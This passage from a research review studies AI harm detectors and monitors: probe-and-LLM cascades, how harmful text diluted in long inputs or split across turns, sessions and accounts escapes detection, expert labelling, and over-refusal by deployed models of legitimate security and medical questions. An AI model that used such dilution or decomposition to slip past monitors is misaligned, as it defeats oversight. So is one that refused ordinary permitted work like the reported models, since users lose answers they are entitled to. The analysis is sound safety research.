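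The most accurate method in the study was a cascade, which combines a probe with a language model prompted to act as a classifier. The probe scores each request, passing those below a lower threshold and flagging those above an upper one. Requests that score in between go to the language model, whose classification is final.

The share of requests that the best cascade sent to Flash is uncertain, because Kramár and colleagues give it as 8 per cent in their main results and about 3 per cent in an appendix. Some cascades cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and had a lower measured error. Beyond a certain point, sending more requests to the language model made the results worse, because the probe correctly classified some requests that the model misclassified. Flash was a better second stage than the more expensive Pro at every level of spending.

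A cascade can correct the probe's errors only when the probe's score is uncertain. In the invented example, an averaging probe gives a 900,000-token text with a harmful passage almost the same score as a harmless text, so it would pass both without sending either to the language model. The probe therefore has to handle long texts well before a second stage can help.

### Long texts outside cybersecurity

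All of the long prompts in the Gemini study contained code, so the study can't show whether length is a special problem for technical text. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) studied general guardrail models on mostly general text. It surrounded harmful and harmless samples from 17 existing test sets with Wikipedia passages, producing texts of 256 to 32,768 words.

Across 15 detectors, counting strict and lenient settings of the same model separately, the average share of harmful texts caught fell by 50 percentage points from the shortest length to the longest. The share of harmless texts passed fell by about 1 point. Llama Guard 3's share of harmful texts caught fell from 66 to 14.5 per cent, and WildGuard's fell from 86 per cent to almost zero. About 40 per cent of WildGuard's outputs at the longest length weren't valid verdicts and counted as errors, but it already caught only 14 per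 cent of harmful texts at 4,096 words. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard fell much less, from 84 to 69 per cent.

Chen and colleagues also made long texts by repeating the harmful sample, to separate the effect of dilution from that of length. The share caught fell from 85 to 68 per cent with these texts, compared with 76 to 25 per cent when harmless text was added instead. Dilution therefore caused most of the loss, and length alone caused some. The researchers also measured attention inside six of the models at the point where each produces its verdict. The share of attention on the harmful sample fell by a factor of three to five as the text grew. This resembles the failure of the attention probe, although guardrail models are far larger and more complicated.

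The pattern changed little when other material replaced the Wikipedia passages. From the shortest length to the longest, the share of harmful samples that six models caught fell by 41 percentage points with everyday chatbot conversations as the filler, 35 points with computer code and 33 points with Chinese text. At every length reported, the models caught more of the harmful samples in code than in conversations. Detection was slightly easier when the filler was on the same subject as the harmful sample than when it was unrelated.

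So the effect of length isn't specific to technical fields, and surrounding a harmful request with technical text doesn't seem to make it worse. But the harmful samples came from general test sets, so the experiment doesn't show whether detectors start to miss chemistry requests at shorter lengths than everyday ones. Length may still cause more errors in technical work, because people who work with code or research papers probably send longer texts. Researchers who compare real requests from two fields would need to match their lengths, or they could mistake an effect of length for an effect of subject.

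One remedy is to split a long text into pieces, check each separately and flag the whole text if any piece is flagged. This has the same weakness as taking the maximum. For texts of 32,768 words, the false positive rate was 35 per cent with pieces of 512 words and 75 per cent with pieces of 64 words. The rates may be higher for real documents, because Chen and colleagues had already removed any Wikipedia passage that a group of guardrail models flagged.

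A good result on short texts doesn't guarantee a good result on long ones. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven language models as monitors on records of AI agents' work that ranged from 2 to 64 turns. When the record lacked the deciding fact, accuracy was about 50 per cent at every length. When the monitors had the information they needed, two were nearly perfect on short records but barely better than chance on long ones.

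### Harm spread over several messages

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) formally defines cumulative harm. A conversation qualifies if it breaks a policy as a whole, a detector that scores each exchange separately never exceeds its threshold, and a detector that also uses the earlier exchanges does exceed its own. Whether a conversation qualifies therefore depends partly on the detectors, since a better single-exchange detector might flag one of the exchanges.

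Test sets for cumulative harm can contain an obvious shortcut. In one older collection, every harmful conversation has three user messages and every harmless one has a single message, so a program that only counts messages gets a perfect score. Mishra and colleagues instead wrote harmful conversations of eight turns and matched them with harmless ones of the same length and topic. Small versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, and a prompted classifier, separated the two groups almost perfectly when given the full transcripts.

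On conversations written by people, the same version of Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.695, while Qwen3Guard's was 0.997. The synthetic test was evidently too easy to reveal this difference. Qwen3Guard's result suggests that a general detector can recognise some cumulative harm if it receives the whole conversation. But the harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections, so Qwen3Guard's score may partly reflect differences in style.

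Supplying the earlier steps helped much less in *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computers. It divides harmful tasks into steps that look harmless individually. No guardrail model flagged more than 5 per cent of the tasks from the first step alone. With all the steps joined together, Llama Guard 3 flagged 27 per cent and three sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged 15 to 17 per cent. Missing context explains some of the misses, but the detectors still missed most of the tasks when given every step. The largest Qwen3Guard model did no better than one with less than a tenth as many parameters, and *AgentHazard* suggests that the training data is the problem. These rates cover only harmful tasks, so they don't show whether joining the steps of harmless tasks would cause more false alarms.

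Harm can also be spread over separate sessions or accounts, so that even a full transcript of one conversation isn't enough to detect it. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) studied this with biology and cybersecurity questions. A monitor that examined many conversations together helped but still often failed to detect the misuse.

The detector in *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) keeps a list of the potentially harmful capabilities that each user has obtained, and flags the user when the list covers enough of a known type of attack. Isak and Dressman argue against keeping a running risk score for each user, because a few important signals would be lost among many harmless sessions, much as a harmful passage is lost in an averaging probe. Harmless sessions can't dilute the list because nothing is ever removed from it. Never removing items could also cause false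 alarms, since a professional might collect many dual-use items for legitimate reasons over years of use.

A detector can also retrieve related requests from earlier sessions and classify them as a group. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026), a guardrail model with 14 billion parameters raised fewer false alarms at this task than models with 8 billion, but it missed more harmful intentions. In the same experiments, better retrieval mattered more than a bigger classifier.

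In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) grouped related activity from different accounts and had a language model review only the suspicious groups. This caught cyber misuse about 30 per cent earlier than checking each transcript separately, and added almost no delay to about 99 per cent of requests. The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. In the main tests, harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 10 or 100 to one, and the ratio on a public service is probably far higher. The harmless traffic consisted of coding and web tasks, so the tests give little evidence of how often such a monitor would mistake a security team's ordinary work, shared among several accounts, for a coordinated attack.

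## Expert labelling and the line between teaching and instruction

Even with the complete text, a detector may have to distinguish an explanation of how something works from instructions that enable the reader to do it. In chemistry and biology, a lecture and a laboratory procedure can use the same terms, so vocabulary alone doesn't separate them. Several developers have asked specialists to make this distinction.

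### What makes a text usable

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the 2025 safety report for a model that can browse the web and use other tools, sorts biological content by how much it would help someone act. General explanations and conceptual overviews are low-risk if they wouldn't directly enable laboratory work or help anyone obtain materials. Content is high-risk if it gives meaningful help with making, changing or using a self-replicating biological agent, even if the goal is a vaccine. A separate category covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says the aim is to withhold enough detail to prevent misuse by novices.

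"Enough detail" combines several features, which the next table applies to two imaginary passages about the same laboratory process.

| Feature | Educational passage | Operational passage |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Names the general method | Gives exact materials, amounts and conditions |
| Completeness | Describes one stage and skips the rest | Covers every stage in order |
| Correctness | Right in outline | Right in the details that decide whether it works |
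| Troubleshooting | None | Explains how each stage tends to fail and how to fix it |
| Availability | In any textbook | Partly from people who have done the work |

Only someone who knows a procedure is likely to notice that a stage is missing or an amount is wrong, though anyone can see whether a passage contains exact amounts. Seven specialists tested a version of ChatGPT agent that had not been trained to refuse, and found that some of its incorrect details could set back a semi-experienced person by months. A non-specialist would probably have rated those answers as just as dangerous as correct ones.

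Troubleshooting advice can be short and contain nothing alarming, yet be more useful than a long overview. OpenAI tests models on questions that only people who have tried the procedure themselves are meant to be able to answer. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) argues that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so OpenAI worries less about a single answer that gets through.

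The availability of the information elsewhere is the hardest feature to judge from the text. Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) argue in *FORTRESS*, a test of safeguards on national security subjects, that an evaluation has to consider how much an answer adds to what a malicious user could already do. That depends on what is already published, so the right label for a passage can change after someone publishes the same information.

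Together, these features show only that a text is operational. A procedure for making aspirin can be specific, complete and correct, so the detector also has to identify what the procedure produces. Because of OpenAI's rule about vaccines, its labels count blocking a vaccine researcher who asks for detailed help as a correct flag, though the researcher would call it a false alarm. A false positive rate measured against those labels excludes such cases.

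### Two places where expertise can be missing

A detector can lack expertise because the people or models that labelled its training data lacked it. A labeller who knows no biology might mark both passages in the table as harmful because they share alarming terms, or both as harmless because their tone is calm. The detector then learns to do the same. Few of the test sets described so far rule this out. Specialists checked only ExpGuard's finance labels, and RefusalBench's risk levels depend on the target protein, not on how much usable detail a request seeks.

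The detector can also have learned too little to interpret a new text, even if every training label was right. Labelled examples of other procedures can teach it that missing stages matter, but not which stages the procedure in the new text needs. A large language model may have learned those stages from other text.

OpenAI's tests give some idea of such models' knowledge in mid-2025. On multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting and unwritten laboratory knowledge, every model tested scored above 63 per cent, the 80th-percentile score among specialists with PhDs, but none scored above the specialists' consensus score of 80 per cent. Another test had 108 open questions, each on how to fix a common laboratory procedure that contained a serious error. Every model scored below 42 per cent, the median score among 19 scientists with PhDs, whose consensus score was 54 per cent.

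The second test is closer to what a detector has to do when it judges whether instructions would work. Newer models may well do better. But the scientists' scores suggest that one specialist can't reliably label correctness, since the typical scientist couldn't fix more than half of the procedures. Combining several specialists' answers raised the score by only 12 points.

### Topic first, then detail

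OpenAI's biology monitor is separate from the model's own refusals and uses two detectors built for the subject. A fast classifier flags text about biology, and a slower reasoning model then assigns the flagged text to a risk category and determines whether the user may see it. The system checks users' messages, the monitored model's use of outside tools and its final answers.

| Stage | What it separates | Source of test labels | Recall | Precision | F1 |
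|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology from other subjects | Synthetic | 96.0% | 73.7% | 0.83 |
| Reasoning monitor | High-risk from other biology | Biology specialists | 83.8% | 64.7% | 0.73 |

Deciding whether a text is about biology takes little expertise, so synthetic labels are probably adequate for the first stage. Its false alarms only use some extra computing, because the second stage makes the final decision. As in the Gemini cascade, the second stage can't catch what the first one misses, so OpenAI chose a threshold that would catch at least 95 per cent of biology text.

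The second stage has to distinguish teaching from instruction. In OpenAI's test, it missed 16 per cent of the high-risk texts, and 35 per cent of its flags were wrong. The company made the test difficult on purpose, with borderline cases and with disguised requests that an earlier version had missed, so both figures are probably worse than they would be on ordinary biology questions. OpenAI also says that it accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous content, and that the monitor will sometimes block safe uses.

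OpenAI doesn't report the number of test examples or the share that were high-risk, and the false positive rate depends on that share. If half the examples were high-risk, the monitor wrongly flagged about 46 per cent of the others, which gives a Youden's J of 0.38. If a quarter were high-risk, it wrongly flagged about 15 per cent of the others, which gives a J of 0.69. The published figures therefore don't show how well the monitor separates high-risk examples from the rest.

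The system for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, still has two stages and now also covers cybersecurity. OpenAI added activation probes to the first stage, which passes a text to the second stage if any of its classifiers flags it. Specialists in biology and cybersecurity, along with other employees, validated the test examples. OpenAI reports that the reasoning monitor performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5.

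An outside test of the whole system shows both kinds of error more clearly, though it doesn't separate the monitor's effect from the model's own refusals. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, used its own collection of requests, which *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal and 4.7 per cent of the harmless ones, which a model should answer. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 66.2 and 1 per cent. J rose from 0.65 to 0.78, but the share of harmless requests refused grew nearly fivefold.

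The test counts an answer as a refusal if a panel of language models judges that it doesn't really answer the request. SecureBio has noted that the remaining answers can vary widely in risk. A general overview in reply to a dangerous request might therefore count as a failure, even though OpenAI's policy would permit it.

### Specialists' lists and talk about the news

Specialists can also supply a list of warning signs. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a separate detector for conversations about nuclear weapons, which the company built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Axios reported on it in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (August 2025). NNSA staff spent a year testing Anthropic's Claude models, then listed indicators that distinguish worrying conversations from ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They kept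 the list at a classification level that let them share it.

Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. Because Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations and NNSA couldn't share classified material, Anthropic generated test prompts from examples that NNSA supplied. NNSA checked whether the classifier's labels matched the expected ones, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

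In this test the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and was right on 96.2 per cent overall. These figures imply that about 73 per cent of the prompts were dangerous. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* says there were more than 300 prompts. If there were 300, only about 80 were harmless, and a detector with a true false positive rate of 3.7 per cent would have a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of them. With that false positive rate, if one in a thousand conversations about nuclear subjects were dangerous, about 39 in 40 flags would be wrong.

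The prompts were also easier than real traffic. Anthropic calls them clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. According to Axios, Anthropic used the synthetic prompts to both train and test the classifier, which could have raised its score further.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, where it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East that had brought nuclear weapons into the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as discussions of current events. Anthropic says the classifier performed well in use but gives no error rates for live traffic. Its example of a correct detection is a set of test prompts from its own staff, who didn't know the classifier was running.

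The synthetic harmless prompts probably contained too little ordinary talk about war, which would make these false alarms the result of a distribution shift between the test and real use. More knowledge of nuclear physics probably wouldn't have prevented them, because any newspaper reader could have told the conversations apart from weapons work.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) had the same trouble with news about Covid. The project filtered a language model's training text so that the model would never learn hazardous biology. Its filters classified documents rather than users' requests, but had to make a similar distinction.

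The first filter was a list of 6,178 terms, including "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", that flagged any document containing two or more of them. To build the list, the researchers used a language model to extract specialist terms from about 15,000 papers on dual-use biology and check that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. They kept a term only if at least 40 per cent of its occurrences in their biology collection were in those papers.

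The list caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents in a test set of papers that specialists had sorted and rewritten versions of those papers, but only 58 per cent of its flags were right. Given the make-up of the test set, it must have flagged about 53 per cent of the harmless documents, for a J of about 0.45. Precision fell to 44 per cent when O'Brien and colleagues added web pages to the test. We can learn little about the list from that drop, because they had chosen the web pages from those it had already flagged. On the main training text, the list flagged 8.4 per cent of all documents, so its false positive rate there was far below 53 per cent.

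In some versions of the pipeline, a small classifier then reviewed the flagged documents. About 37 per cent of its 198,184 training examples were papers from collections curated by specialists. Language models supplied the rest by rewriting papers in other styles or labelling web pages.

The specialists' labels applied to whole papers and mostly recorded their subject. The hazardous group included papers that specialists had used to write exam questions on dual-use biology. The harmless group contained papers on general biology, chosen partly by excluding those with certain keywords. O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite each hazardous paper as a lecture, an exam and an article, and kept the original label on each version. This suited their aim, since a model can learn hazardous facts from a lecture as well as from a procedure. But these labels would train a detector to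 recognise a subject, without training it to separate teaching from instruction within that subject.

Even after the second filter, the rejected documents included a report on oil prices that mentioned a new strain of Covid, an article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code. The researchers think their false positive rates are probably high, but they didn't measure them on the real training text because labelling enough of it would have been too much work.

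Some of these errors came from a deliberately strict threshold. The classifier rejected any document with a section that scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, which removed about 5 per cent of the documents in the final phase of training. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed about 2 per cent. The strict setting did little harm in this project, because a language model can learn well without every article about basketball. Average scores on general knowledge tests were 56.1 per cent without filtering and between 55.5 and 57.9 per cent with it. A detector with the same error rates would do much more harm in a chatbot, where each false alarm may leave someone without an answer.

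O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt. This suggests that a developer might make up for a detector's missing knowledge by putting the relevant facts in its written policy, though the experiment didn't test detectors.

### A checklist for each request

A general policy relies on words such as "detailed" and "actionable", which two graders can interpret differently. Knight and colleagues tried to avoid this in FORTRESS by having specialists write four to seven yes-or-no questions for each harmful request. Of the 500 requests in the public set, 180 concern chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Three language models answer each question about a model's response, and the majority verdict counts.

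In the printed example, the request is for a laboratory procedure for a banned chemical weapon. Graders answer separate questions about whether the response gives instructions for making a weapon prohibited by treaty, exact quantities, the specialised equipment needed and the necessary reaction conditions. This lets them check specificity and completeness one item at a time. If graders disagree, the researchers can see which feature caused the disagreement.

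The questions in the example don't cover whether the quantities are correct, so an invented procedure could score as high as one that works. The harmless counterpart is a request for a procedure for making aspirin, and a good answer would also contain quantities, equipment and conditions. Only the question about the treaty distinguishes the two, and to answer it the grader has to identify the substance from its formal chemical name. The specialist's questions reduce the knowledge the grader needs, but the language models still have to supply some of it.

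Knight and colleagues measured how often models themselves refused the harmless counterpart of each harmful request. Scores across all subjects included 1.4 out of 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 21.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These scores don't show where the models drew the line between teaching and instruction, because the counterparts differ from the harmful requests in different ways. The aspirin request is still for instructions, but for a different product. Another counterpart keeps the subject, a famous robbery, but is a request for its history instead of an updated plan.

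Checklists of this kind are practical for testing, but specialists can't write questions for every new request a deployed detector screens. Knight and colleagues also left out offensive cybersecurity because, they say, it is hard to set an objective threshold for risk and to separate harmful from legitimate uses. Developers of cybersecurity detectors face the same difficulty but have to choose a threshold anyway.

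### What disagreement does to an error rate

Specialists don't always agree on where the line is. Biologists labelled the test examples for OpenAI's 2025 monitor and calibrated their labels against one another. Calibration makes labels more consistent, but it removes the evidence of how often the biologists disagreed at first. Other test sets exclude disputed examples, which also hides disagreement. The collection of cybersecurity requests, for instance, kept only those on which three experts agreed.

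One of OpenAI's exercises shows how far an overall judgement can differ from a checklist score. Sixteen people with doctorates relevant to biosafety looked for unsafe behaviour in ChatGPT agent before its release. They submitted 179 sets of conversations, of which they believed 110 (61 per cent) were unsafe and 69 were safe but deserved a review. Each submission came with a checklist of specific content, and only 16 (9 per cent) exceeded OpenAI's thresholds for biological risk. The specialists therefore considered at least 94 submissions unsafe that scored below the thresholds. They were trying to find failures, so they may have submitted doubtful cases.

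The agreement figures for WildGuard's annotators and for the bankers who checked ExpGuard don't show how often chemists, lay readers and language models would agree about the same chemistry text.

Labelling mistakes can make a good detector look bad. Suppose a test has 1,000 texts, 200 of them harmful, and specialists mislabel a random 10 per cent of each kind. They label 260 texts as harmful, but only 180 of those are. A perfect detector flags only the 200 harmful texts, so it appears to miss 80 of the 260. It therefore has a measured miss rate of 31 per cent, a measured false positive rate of 2.7 per cent and a measured J of 0.67 instead of 1.

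More generally, if the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the detector's own:

measured J = true J × (h + s − 1)

Here h is the share of "harmful" labels that are right and s is the share of "harmless" labels that are right. In the example, h is 0.69 and s is 0.97, so every detector's J shrinks by about a third.

This could make a detector appear worse on technical text than on general text when it is equally good at both. Suppose a detector has a true J of 0.80 on each, and the share of harmful texts is the same, but labellers mislabel 3 per cent of the general texts and 10 per cent of the technical ones. The detector's measured J would be 0.71 on general text and 0.53 on technical text.

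The formula fails when the detector makes the same mistakes as the labellers, which is likely if the detector learned from labels that the same people or models produced. A detector that reproduced every label in the example would have a measured J of 1 and rank above the perfect detector. Its true J would be 0.80, because it would miss 10 per cent of the harmful texts and flag 10 per cent of the harmless ones.

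When specialists disagree because they accept different levels of risk, there may be no correct label. A researcher can then report the detector's error rates against each specialist's labels, and score each specialist against the others in the same way. If the detector agrees with the specialists about as well as they agree with one another, its remaining errors are not good evidence that it lacks their knowledge.

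## Records from deployed systems in cybersecurity and biology

Records of real use avoid one weakness of test sets, because nobody wrote the requests to fit a category of harm. However, the requests rarely come with reliable labels. A researcher can sometimes infer from the source that a request was legitimate, but records seldom contain proof that a user meant harm. They are therefore more useful for measuring false alarms than misses.

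### Students defending a network

In the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live computer systems while professionals attack them. Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI analysed 2,390 requests that students had sent to language models during the competition (*Defensive Refusal Bias*, 2026). They treated every request as legitimate and counted the models' refusals, but didn't test a separate harm detector.

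The models refused 12.2 per cent of the 2,390 requests. The rate was 19.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2 for GPT-4o and 6.6 for Llama 3.3, all released in 2024. The models can't all have received the same requests, because the total isn't divisible by three, so some of the difference may come from what the students asked each one.

Refusal rates also varied by task. The models refused 43.8 per cent of requests about system hardening (making a computer's settings more secure), 34.3 per cent about malware analysis, 22.7 per cent about assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9 per cent about responding to an incident. They refused no requests about analysing logs.

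In these figures, Campbell and colleagues included plain refusals, answers that deflected the question, and answers too general to act on. In a blog post about the study, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) calls the whole 12.2 per cent outright refusals and says that vague answers would raise the figure, but by the paper's definition the figure already includes them.

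A program identified the refusals by searching for set phrases, such as "I can't help". Its list also included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which a helpful answer about malware might easily contain. The reported refusal rate for malware analysis may therefore be too high.

Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand. The program had classified half as refusals, the researchers classified 35 per cent as refusals, and the two agreed on 80 per cent of the answers. The researchers therefore confirmed 65 of the program's 100 refusals and found 5 more among the other 100 answers. If the sample was balanced by design and the same error rates hold for the full set, the corrected refusal rate is about 12.3 per cent, almost the same as the published one. But about a third of the answers the program counted as refusals weren't refusals, so comparisons between tasks are less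 reliable than the total.

Campbell attributes the difference between tasks to wording, since people can discuss logs without using words that suggest an attack. This explanation fits malware analysis but not system hardening, which had the highest refusal rate even though it mostly concerns passwords, settings and updates. There may have been few hardening requests. When the researchers predicted refusals from task type alone, the AUROC was only 0.569, barely better than guessing, which suggests that few requests fell into the tasks with high refusal rates.

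### Attack words and claims of authorisation

The researchers listed 11 words associated with attacks, including "exploit", "payload" and "bypass". The models refused 30.5 per cent of requests that contained at least one of these words and 11.2 per cent of the others, a ratio of 2.72.

The published rates imply that only about 118 requests contained any of the listed words, and that the models refused about 36 of them. The other 255 refusals, 88 per cent of the total, were for requests with none of the listed words. The list therefore can't explain most of the refusals, though unlisted words may have caused some of those 255.

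The students wrote different requests for different purposes, yet the paper describes those without attack words as "semantically equivalent" to those with them. A request about a payload may well be for something riskier than a request about a firewall. The rewording experiment in an appendix, presented as causal evidence, couldn't measure the effect of the attack terms, because the printed instructions were for a language model to remove mentions of authorisation and keep those terms.

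Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict refusals from embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a text. The AUROC was 0.827 with embeddings alone and 0.572 with only attack words and statements of authorisation. This difference doesn't establish their conclusion that the models respond to closeness in meaning to harmful content and not to simple keywords. A word list that matches 5 per cent of requests can't predict refusals well, even if the words triple the chance of a refusal. At the refusal rates in the study, the attack words alone would give an AUROC of about 0.54. Embeddings also carry information about vocabulary, so their higher score could reflect words as well as meaning.

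More surprisingly, the models refused more often when students said their work was authorised. They refused 21.8 per cent of requests in which students wrote that they were on the defending team or that the work was for the competition, and 11.6 per cent of the rest. Among requests with an attack word, they refused 50 per cent of those with a statement of authorisation and 28.7 per cent of those without one. The published rates imply that only about ten requests contained both an attack word and a statement of authorisation.

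The researchers tested whether claims of authorisation caused refusals by having refused requests rewritten without them. The refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. They suggest that the models treat such a claim as a sign that the task is sensitive, or have learned in training to associate it with attackers. But a language model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. If the researchers retested only the refused requests, some of the fall would have happened without any rewriting. Sending those requests again unchanged would have shown how much of the fall to expect from repetition alone.

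RefusalBench reported a similar result with a system prompt that described the user as a qualified researcher. Missing context could still be a cause of both results, because a model could reasonably give an unverified claim little weight. Treating the claim as evidence of harm would make sense only if attackers made it more often than defenders. The competition data can't show whether they do, because it contains no requests from attackers.

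For the same reason, the study gives no miss rate or Youden's J, and a model that never refused anything would get a perfect score. Some of the refusals might also seem sensible to someone who saw only the text. In one example, a student asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train team members for a try-out. An attacker could have sent nearly the same request, although the source shows that this one was legitimate.

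### Fable 5's classifiers

Those models date from 2024. Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only a small number of vetted partners can use, but with separate harm detectors added for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When one of these detectors flagged an exchange, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Users whose harmless requests were flagged therefore usually still got an answer, but from the weaker model.

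Anthropic built these classifiers for the subjects they cover, so their false alarms aren't direct evidence about detectors trained on everyday conversation. A detector built for biology could still make mistakes because its training data contained too little of some kinds of biology. More simply, Anthropic may have designed the classifier to block a whole area, including harmless questions, or chosen a threshold that prevents a few misses but causes many false alarms.

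Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a range of probably harmless requests that the cybersecurity classifiers block anyway in case a few are dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The system card reports very low rates of unnecessary refusal on general policy topics such as user wellbeing. Fable 5 therefore refused more harmless requests in technical fields than in general conversation, as Anthropic had designed it to do.

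Anthropic later published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual-use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known users |
| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
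| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from some blocks in the safety margin |

Under this policy, blocking a penetration tester is a correct decision, as blocking a vaccine researcher can be under OpenAI's. Anthropic writes that legitimate work in the high-risk category differs from harmful work in its context, namely who is doing it and with what authority. The classifiers mostly lack this information, so Anthropic chose to block both kinds of work.

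With one of the rules, Anthropic wanted to block Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, but allow it to find easier ones. Understanding the request isn't enough to apply this rule, because a programmer who asks for a code check doesn't know which kind of flaw the code contains. A classifier would also have to judge how hard the flaw is to find, and the answer changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

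### What security researchers reported

TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) quotes Matt Suiche, an experienced security researcher. He complained that a request for "secure code" caused a fallback because the system treated it as security work rather than good programming practice. He thought the classifiers worked from keywords. Another researcher said that even asking for a code review triggered them. Someone at an AI security start-up told TechCrunch that it was better to start strict and relax the rules later.

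Anthropic lists secure coding as benign, so Suiche's example is a false alarm under the company's own policy. A keyword may have triggered it, but a classifier that recognised the general subject, or one with a low threshold, could also flag the same request.

*Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a reporter's similar experience with biology. Simple questions about cancer caused a fallback, including one about how cancer misinformation spreads online, which needs no biology to answer. According to the on-screen notice, the safeguards flag messages on "most cybersecurity or biology topics" and may flag harmless ones. A classifier that reacts to any mention of a disease would produce this error, whether it learned the association by accident or Anthropic intended it to cover the whole topic.

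Anthropic retrained the cybersecurity classifier in June, after outside researchers reported a gap, and acknowledged that the new version flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. In July, Luta Security, a security company, complained that Fable 5 now fell back when given routine defensive tasks, and mocked the biology filter for reacting to bee flatulence.

It is hard to establish how often this happened. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said at launch that more than 95 per cent of sessions had no fallback. In comments that SecurityWeek collected, Varin Khera of the security company SECStrike.ai called the remaining 5 per cent a false positive rate. He said his team had seen many more fallbacks than that, often on routine terms such as CVEs, the standard reference numbers for known software flaws.

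The two accounts are compatible because Anthropic's figure is the share of all sessions with a fallback, including sessions about recipes and essays. If 4 per cent of sessions concerned biology or cybersecurity, the classifiers could interrupt every one of them and leave the other 96 per cent untouched. Calculating the false positive rate for security professionals would require a count of their harmless requests alone, which neither Anthropic's figure nor Khera's remark provides.

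### Medical questions that Fable 5 refused

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. In July 2026, they sent Fable 5 each question from eight biomedical test sets once, without a system prompt, and recorded refusals separately from wrong answers.

| Test set | Questions | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| RareBench (rare diseases) | 1,122 | 99.4% |
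| PathVQA (images of tissue) | 171 | 41.5% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedQA (US medical licensing exam) | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text (specialist exams) | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, images | 400 | 8.0% |

Fable 5 refused nothing in the other two sets, which cover radiology. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 each refused at most 0.4 per cent of the questions in the four text sets. The main exception on images was Opus 4.8, which refused 7 per cent of one radiology set.

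Most of these refusals probably came from a separate classifier. On RareBench, every refused request ended with the refusal status and no text. On the text version of MedXpertQA, 266 of the 305 refusals were also empty, but the other 39 contained substantial medical reasoning, so in those cases the block came after the model had begun to answer. This fits Anthropic's description of classifiers that check both requests and answers. The records showed no fallback to Opus 4.8, and the researchers received a refusal where a user of Anthropic's app would have received the older model's answer.

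Fable 5 failed to answer 258 MedQA questions correctly, 222 of them because it refused. The other three models all answered 215 of those 258 correctly, and Fable 5 was right on 96.6 per cent of the MedQA questions it did answer, so difficulty doesn't explain the refusals. But the classifier is a separate, smaller system and may not have had the main model's knowledge of medicine.

Most of the MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused were about basic science. Step 1 of the US medical licensing exam tests subjects such as physiology and pharmacology, while the later steps test patient care. Step 1 questions made up 92.3 per cent of the refusals and 45.1 per cent of the answered questions. Those shares imply that Fable 5 refused about 30 per cent of Step 1 questions and 3 per cent of the others.

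The image version of MedXpertQA, which has its own labels for question types, showed nearly the same split in refusals. Fable 5 refused about 29 per cent of the basic-science questions and 4 per cent of the rest, although the basic-science figure comes from only 20 refusals. Many of the refused questions described a patient but tested knowledge of a mechanism, such as how a drug acts on a receptor.

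A classifier that guards against biological and chemical weapons might well be more sensitive to molecular mechanisms than to decisions about patient care, since someone making such a weapon would need to understand the mechanisms. The split doesn't show whether the classifier responded to the kind of knowledge or only to its vocabulary, because Step 1 questions presumably contain more molecule names, and Okonkwo and colleagues didn't reword them.

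### The rare-disease refusals

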